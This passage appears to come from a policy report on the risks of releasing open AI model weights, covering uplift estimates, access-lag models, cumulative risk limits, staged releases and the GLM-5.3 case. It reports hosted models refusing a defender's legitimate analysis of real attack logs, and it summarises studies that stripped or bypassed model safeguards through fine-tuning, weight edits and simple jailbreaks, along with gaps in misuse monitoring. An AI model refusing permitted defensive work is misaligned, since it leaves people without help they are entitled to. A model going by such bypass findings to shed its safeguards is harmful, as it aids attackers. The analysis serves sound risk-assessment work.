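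AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. On this view, a safeguard can be valuable even if a risk assessment can count on it for only a few months, because the defences built in that time remain.

The invented example shows how large this effect could be. With a six-month lag, the safeguards directly prevent 0.33. If defenders use the six months to cut the damage per success by 20%, the yearly risk from an open model is 0.8 instead of 1.0. After about 20 months, that reduction of 0.2 a year has prevented more harm than the blocked requests did. But the reduction counts as a benefit of the delay only if defenders use the time, and only for improvements they wouldn't have made in time otherwise. The Firefox result is a reason for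 caution, since a fix that developers have written but users haven't installed can help attackers.

People in the field disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

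### Whose access does withholding delay?

Commey (2026) models this disagreement mathematically. An average lag doesn't show that some people can get around a restriction and others can't. A state agency might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or train its own model on a hosted model's answers, but the volunteers who maintain free software usually can't. If attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do, keeping a model closed delays the defenders more.

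The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic misusers and defenders. If a developer withholds a model, each member of a group has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute, at a rate λ. The average wait is 1/λ. Immediate release therefore adds this much expected capability to a group, compared with withholding, at a point t years later:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

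Here q is how useful the model is to that group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that a member still has no substitute. In Commey's example settings, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 13 months on average for a substitute, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17 months. If q = 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'.

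Opportunistic misusers may have almost no alternative to the model, so releasing its weights gives them nearly its full benefit. The novices in the biological safety case are probably in this group, at least until someone publishes a comparable open model. After that, they have a substitute too, and withholding another equally capable model protects much less.

But release can easily help adversaries more than defenders. If defenders have better alternatives (λ = 1.5, against 0.2 for adversaries), release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. Adversaries can also gain more when a model is much more useful for attack than for defence, even if they would have found a substitute sooner than defenders.

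Commey then compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, including a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights. The table shows the results with the example settings and how often each policy came out best across 2,048 combinations of settings.

| Policy | Welfare with the example settings | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or restricted access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
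| Early access for selected defenders, then open release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open release with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the settings for illustration, so these shares aren't probabilities that a policy is right. They also depend heavily on how wide the ranges of settings are. Hosted access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

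How the results change with the assumptions is more useful than the totals. The share for hosted access falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for how quickly adversaries find substitutes to 12.9% in the fastest quarter. It rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. In this model, the case for hosting depends more on how much harm people with few alternatives would do than on how fast well-resourced adversaries find substitutes. The number and ability of novices are therefore especially important for biological misuse.

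Early access helps only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. With the example settings, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average, and a one-year period succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months, the chance of success falls to 11%, and extending the period indefinitely would hardly raise it. The length of a head start is therefore of little use without an estimate of how quickly defenders can act.

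Commey also considers a state that already has a substitute for the model. Withholding the model then doesn't change the state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding is worthwhile only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh the benefits of release.

Hosted safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, it first tried models behind commercial APIs, but they refused requests that contained real attack commands. The company instead analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, and Hugging Face still recommends keeping safeguards on hosted models. But the uplift model doesn't account for effects on defenders. If safeguards slow defenders down, a developer that counts only the attackers' requests that safeguards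 block will overstate their benefit.

Nobody has measured the rates in Commey's model. The lags in the table above can't replace them, because some people may lack the hardware or skill to run a published model, and a sophisticated adversary may not need to wait for publication. For now, Commey's model is more useful for identifying what an argument about delay assumes than for choosing a policy.

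### Five releases under one limit

A limit on marginal risk can let total risk build up when many developers apply it in turn. Suppose five developers each publish a model that adds 0.25 to the yearly risk, measured from the best open model at the time. Each increase is below the limit of 0.3, so each release passes. Together they raise the yearly risk by 1.25, from 0.13 to 1.38.

The order of releases can turn a failure into a pass. The example model has a risk of 1.32, so it fails when the existing open model has a risk of 0.9, because it adds 0.42. If a competitor first publishes a model with a risk of 1.10, that model adds 0.20 and passes. The example model then adds 0.22 and passes too, although the total increase is still 0.42. A single developer could get the same result by publishing an intermediate version first.

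Measurement error makes this worse. Tests often show no clear difference between a new model and the best existing one, as several of OpenAI's comparisons did for gpt-oss. Five increases in a row could each be too small for the tests to detect and still add up to a large one.

Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that each developer controls only its own release. Because the earlier models would remain available, the fifth developer would prevent at most 0.25 by withholding its own, and perhaps almost nothing if someone else published an equally capable model a month later. This is correct about the fifth developer's decision, but it doesn't make the total of 1.25 acceptable, since the five developers together could have prevented all of it by withholding their models.

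The sum can also be misleading. If the five developers had all published at once and measured their models from the same starting point, the total increase would be close to 0.25, because people would use whichever model helped most. If better defences removed 0.1 of risk between each release and the next, the net increase from five successive releases would be 0.85. An assessor has to know which models were in each baseline and what else changed between releases.

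A cumulative baseline would avoid the problem by measuring every release from a fixed starting point, such as the 0.13 with no model. This is close to the original method of Kapoor and colleagues, in which the assessor estimates existing risk without open models. It would require several things that don't exist yet:

- a common method, so that estimates from different companies are comparable
- a shared record of released models, including modified versions and new tools that make old models more dangerous
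- regular corrections for better or worse defences
- a rule for dividing the remaining allowance among developers

The last of these is particularly difficult. If the total limit were 0.3, the first of the five releases would use 0.25 and leave 0.05, so the second developer would exceed the limit by adding the same amount. This would give companies a reason to publish early. The limit would also bind only those who accepted it, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a company should publish an advanced model's weights.

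A strict version of the limit would have odd results once existing open models had exceeded it. If they already give a risk of 0.9, which is 0.77 above the starting point, no developer could release a model that added even 0.01. Withholding that model would prevent only 0.01 of risk and would give up whatever benefits it had. A developer could instead publish both the marginal figure, 0.01, and the cumulative figure, 0.78. The marginal figure is the better guide to the developer's own decision, and governments and defenders can use the cumulative figure to see how much risk they now have to deal with by other means.

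## What can a developer count instead after releasing weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer count its classifiers, identity checks and bans as safeguards in a risk assessment. It may still be able to count measures that constrain a person who already has the weights and wants to do harm. Filtering the training data partly does this, as do some defences outside AI, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most other measures only help honest users or slow the spread of the weights.

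### What written frameworks say

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework as a companion to a broader one by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. For models of intermediate risk, the broader framework relies on know-your-customer checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. Tse and colleagues point out that an open release rules out all three. They also tell developers to repeat the relevant tests when they change how a model is released.

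The framework sorts open releases into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that others have stripped of refusals or trained for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, admit only vetted researchers or particular uses, or offer an API while it evaluates a release of the weights |
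| Red | The model crosses a limit set for a domain such as biological or cyber misuse | Suspend or postpone the release; if the weights are already public, rely on defences elsewhere in society |

Tse and colleagues recommend reducing risk until it is acceptable, but they don't say what evidence should move a model from the yellow zone to green. This gap matters because a staged release may end with publishing the weights, which also ends the controls that made the risk tolerable. By then the model ought to meet the green condition, either because tests have shown less danger than the developer feared or because society has prepared.

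The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guideline for complying with the EU's AI Act, also advises developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures before release, according to Özcan and colleagues. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the Code encourages them to focus on early safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. Tse and colleagues add that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties once the changes significantly affect the model's capabilities or risk. This rule may influence a company that adapts an open model for sale, but someone planning an attack will ignore it.

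OpenAI compared a maliciously fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss with one of the capability levels in its Preparedness Framework, so the assessment gave no credit to refusals or hosted controls. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against its own framework and a moving baseline of other models, without outside oversight. Outside reviewers did advise OpenAI, but they had no say over the release. Within weeks of it, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

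Outsiders can check what a company counted only if it publishes the assessment. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, among other documents, for the admission that methods of monitoring released models remain underdeveloped.

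### What still binds someone who has the weights

The table applies the test to each measure and shows which part of the uplift model it could change.

| Measure | Does it bind a misuser who has the weights? | What it could change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Partly; the misuser has to supply what is missing | The chance of success with the model |
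| Tamper-resistant training | Until someone defeats it and shares the result | The time needed to get past safeguards |
| Guard model shipped with the weights | No | Nothing, for a determined misuser |
| Licence terms | No, unless the misuser depends on a company that obeys them | The share of actors who can use the model |
| Controls on who may download | No; they act only before a person has the file | The share of actors who can use the model |
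| Removal of modified copies by hosting platforms | No; it slows people who are still looking for one | The share of actors who can use the model, for a while |
| DNA-order screening and other defences outside AI | Yes, if the project needs what the defence controls | The chance of success or the damage, with and without the model |

### Leaving dangerous material out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information without removing it, and further training can reverse the effect. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the data before training starts, an attacker has less to recover. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available. They cite several recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models whose developers added safeguards later, with no loss of performance on unrelated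 tasks.

Thinking Machines gives a reason to expect filtering training data to work in biology. Much of the relevant knowledge consists of experimental findings, such as which conditions and materials worked, which a model learns from particular documents and would have trouble deducing. But the company presents this as a hypothesis, since a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what it never read. The line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may also be too unclear for a filter to apply.

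Someone misusing the model can also give it the missing documents, such as through a search tool. Tse and colleagues say that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied this way. OpenAI had filtered some biological texts out of gpt-oss's training data, yet the fine-tuned copy, which could browse the web, outscored experts on written questions about biological threats. Nobody knows how much higher it would have scored without the filter.

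A developer should not make a separate deduction for filtering. If its success curve comes from a copy of the model that testers have trained for harm and connected to tools, the curve already reflects any protection that filtering still gives, and a further deduction would count that protection twice.

In the invented example, the yearly uplift after release was 1.19 and the limit was 0.3. To bring the uplift down to the limit and change the decision, filtering would have to remove about 76% of the extra success that the model gives its users. If it removed all of the model's help for actors who work for one or three months, but six-month actors could restore what was missing, the uplift would still be 0.70, the same as when only six-month actors can run the model.

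Filtering looks less promising against cyber misuse, where a model can learn by practising. Z.ai reports in its model card *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A developer can skip such training, but a well-resourced attacker could then do it with the released weights.

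### Making safeguards hard to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to tie safeguards so closely to the rest of the model that removing them takes almost as much work as training a new model. Current methods fall well short of this. Tse and colleagues report that "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge, has turned out to hide it, and that researchers have undone leading methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tests of these safeguards can also make them look more durable than they are. In a newer approach, developers put selected abilities in a separate part of the model and withhold that part at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

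In the uplift model, tamper resistance would be an initial delay, like the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. In the invented example, a two-month delay of that kind kept the risk to 0.38 a year. But every user of a hosted model faces the delay, whereas once the weights are released, one team that defeats tamper-resistant training can publish the result and cut the delay to nearly zero for everyone else. A developer could count only the time until that happens, and would need evidence from attackers at least as capable as the best team likely to try.

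Resistance to jailbreaks is not a substitute for hosted safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might withstand jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. With GLM-5.3, attackers may not need to change the weights. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this result. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic also weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights, and that the model could still do most of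 its normal work.

Guard models give even less protection against such a user. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and the model card describes no screening system for downloaders to use. Even if Z.ai had supplied one, a misuser could have left it off. For honest companies, Thinking Machines points to gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that OpenAI trained from gpt-oss to check content against a written policy.

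### Licences, downloads and platforms

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only after finding out about a violation. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. A licence is even less likely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

The licence for GLM-5.3 is aimed at companies that run the model for others. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports that operators above a certain revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai. This could matter because many people can't run the model themselves. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 GB. People without such a machine need a hosting service, which can check identities, filter requests and ban accounts.

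In the invented example, the release stayed within the limit when only one actor in five, chosen at random, could run the model. That result assumed that everyone else got no help from it. The assumption is false if hosting services offer the model without controls, so a developer that relies on hardware cost also has to show that the available services screen their customers. The GLM-5.3 licence doesn't ensure such screening, because a misuser can choose a service below its revenue threshold. noze's *GLM-5.3* says that the threshold is so high that no European company of normal size would reach it, and that the smaller Flash version carries no such condition.

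Controls at download could work better at first. A developer might give the weights only to organisations it has vetted, and Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that some future models may be available only to verified users for approved purposes. But each recipient holds a complete copy that could leak. If, hypothetically, each recipient had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak among 100 recipients would be about 10% within a year and 39% within five years. With 1,000 recipients, it would be about 63% in the first year. Controlled downloads should therefore get less credit in a risk assessment as the number of recipients grows, and none after a public leak.

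Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove modified copies, and Tse and colleagues consider them the natural place for checks that the developer can no longer make. Use restrictions often disappear, though, when someone uploads a modified version. The GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face listed 410,074 downloads in the past month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. One person may download the model many times, so the count isn't the number of copies in use, but it suggests that a platform would have to act very quickly to keep a file scarce.

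Developers can also embed marks in the weights or in the model's output to trace a copy to its source. According to Tse and colleagues, people can defeat these methods with some effort, but the marks make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards. Fear of being traced might deter some people, but nobody has good evidence of how many, so a cautious developer would give this deterrent effect no credit.

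### Defences that work whichever model someone uses

DNA-order screening is a clearer example of a safeguard that still applies after weights are released than any measure attached to the model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check what was ordered and who ordered it. Someone with a fully unrestricted model still faces these checks if their project requires buying DNA. Tse and colleagues include mandatory checks among the ways to make society more resilient, and Petropoulos and colleagues call for more rigorous ones. Neither group measures how many attempts screening stops, and the expert forecast that includes screening gives only its combined effect with closed weights and jailbreak safeguards.

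Screening also applies when no model is involved, so it lowers both risks in the uplift formula. Suppose it stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and the model doesn't help anyone avoid it. In the invented example:

| Situation | Risk before the new screening | Risk with it | Uplift with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.13 | 0.065 | – |
| Hosted model | 0.345 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
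| Released model | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.595 |

The screening prevents a lot of harm, but the release still fails. To bring the uplift down to 0.3, screening would have to stop about three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and it would have to be in place by the time people could use the weights.

A developer can easily count this defence twice. Experts who estimate the chance of success probably have today's screening in mind, in which case their estimate already includes it. Only an improvement that the experts left out can justify lowering the estimate further. The developer also does not control the companies that do the screening. If those companies relax their checks, the risk from the released model rises and the developer cannot respond.

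Cyber misuse has no single checkpoint of this kind. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software needs no supplier, and defenders have to fix the flaw and get users to install the fix. Time matters much more here, which is the main argument for releasing a model in stages.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks, saying the model had become better than expected at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, told reporters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

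Tse and colleagues describe a release to vetted security partners first and then through the API, but press accounts suggest that these stages overlapped. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was available in Z.ai's coding products and API on the day of the announcement. Abdullahi reports that Z.ai restricted the sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. Both reports can be true if the public received a more limited service. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

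The work with security partners was useful. Z.ai says that it and security teams in China found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. But at the time of the announcement, only 53 findings were public, and thousands were still under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Some projects may have fixed flaws quietly, but two weeks is a short time for volunteers to check so many flaws and release fixes, and for users to install them.

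Under Commey's formula, a head start succeeds only if defenders finish before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. With the example settings, which are illustrative, the chance of success is 70% for a one-year head start and 9% for a two-week one. Z.ai may have started notifying projects before 14 August, which would improve the odds. Anthropic gave defenders considerably longer with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and offered to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

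The model card reports capability scores but no results from the safety evaluations, and Tse and colleagues don't explain why Z.ai considered those evaluations sufficient, so it is hard to tell what Z.ai learned about the safety of publishing the weights. Z.ai had also said that the most sensitive cyber functions would be available only to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. A company can enforce that on its own service, but for people who have the weights, the restriction depends on the model's refusals, which Fasano and colleagues got past in most of their attempts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, in contrast to the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

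### The stages Thinking Machines proposes

Thinking Machines describes a slower path, with different groups receiving different kinds of access:

- Defenders use the model early through an API, so that they can find weaknesses and repair them.
- Vetted defenders may also fine-tune it and build tools that detect or block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers get full access to the weights and internal workings under controlled conditions.
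- The public uses the model while the company monitors for misuse.

Thinking Machines says the sequence need not end with publishing the weights. A company could stop at hosted fine-tuning and keep the weights on its own servers. Users could do more harm with this than with an ordinary API, but the company can still monitor them and withdraw access. It can therefore offer many of the benefits of open weights and count part of the protection from hosted safeguards in its risk assessment. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this option.

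These stages produce different kinds of evidence. The researchers with full access can remove the safeguards and test what remains, so their findings apply directly to the released weights. Defenders with early access can repair software, and those repairs remain after release. In the monitored public stage, the developer learns how people behave when they know that a company can watch and ban them. Thinking Machines says it still has to decide what evidence should allow a model to advance from one stage to the next.

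### Why a clean record doesn't carry over

The decision to publish a model's weights depends on the model's risk without hosted safeguards. A developer might cite having seen no serious harm in six months of public access as a reason to publish, but that record reflects the post-mitigation risk, with those safeguards in place.

The record is weak evidence even about the hosted model. In the invented example, the hosted model leads to 0.345 successful attempts a year. If these occur independently, there is an 84% chance of seeing none in six months. If the developer had underestimated the risk fivefold, the chance would still be 42%. Six months without a success should therefore only about halve the developer's odds that the risk is five times the estimate rather than equal to it. Two weeks without one would be almost no evidence, because the corresponding chances are 99% and 94%. The example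 safety case also counts only projects of at least two weeks as attempts, so hardly any attempt could start and finish in that time.

Failed and suspected attempts are more common than successes, and a developer can learn more from them. But the number it observes is too low for two reasons. The monitor misses some misusers, and other people never try because they expect someone to be watching. A rough correction is:

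attempts after release = attempts observed / (d × s)

Here d is the share of misusers that the monitor detects, and s is the share of would-be misusers who use the hosted model despite the controls. Suppose staff confirm 20 attempts in six months. If the monitor detects half of all misusers (d = 0.5), there were 40 attempts. If only half of the people who would misuse a downloaded copy were willing to use the hosted model (s = 0.5), the developer should expect 80 attempts in a similar period after release.

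The developer can estimate d by hiring testers to act like misusers and counting how many it catches. It has no comparable way to estimate s, because people who stay away leave no record. The logs also understate how persistent misusers are. Someone who gives up after ten blocked requests might have continued for months with a model that answered, so the developer can't simply reuse the time invested from its logs in the new estimate.

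The early partner stages provide even less evidence about misuse. A company chooses partners it expects to behave well, so their good conduct is evidence only that the selection worked.

A developer learns much more from serious harm during a monitored stage than from its absence. If people cause serious harm despite the controls, they could probably cause at least as much without them, so the developer has a strong reason to stop the release. The developer can also use the logs to find kinds of misuse that nobody had tested for and add them to tests of the unguarded model. This may be the best use of a monitored stage, because the developer can still act on what it learns.

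### Do open weights make defenders stronger?

Some supporters of open release argue that publishing weights can also add protection. Z.ai said at the launch that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers of closed models shouldn't control them. It announced a programme called Open Source Shield to audit selected projects and give defenders access to the model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to help, which supports their argument. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the GLM-5.3 release, agree that defenders can benefit from the model's abilities.

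Events since the release give this side some support. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But victims seldom learn which model an attacker used, and no developer has logs of how people used their downloaded copies. An attack that took six weeks to prepare might also not have happened yet.

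This benefit lowers the estimated chance that a misuse attempt succeeds or the estimated damage if it does, but only the part that a hosted version couldn't provide counts. Other benefits of openness, such as research or support for neglected languages, don't reduce misuse. A developer can weigh them against the risk when deciding whether to release the weights, but shouldn't subtract them from the risk estimate.

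Attackers and defenders get the weights on the same day, but defenders have to find flaws, write fixes and persuade users to install them before anyone is safer. In the invented example, the released model's uplift over five years was 5.95. If defenders' use of the weights reduced the damage by 20% from the first day, the total would be about 4.6, or about 4.9 if the same reduction began after a year. Both figures are far above the 1.5 that the developer's yearly limit allows over five years, so the developer would have to show a much larger reduction to rely on defenders alone.
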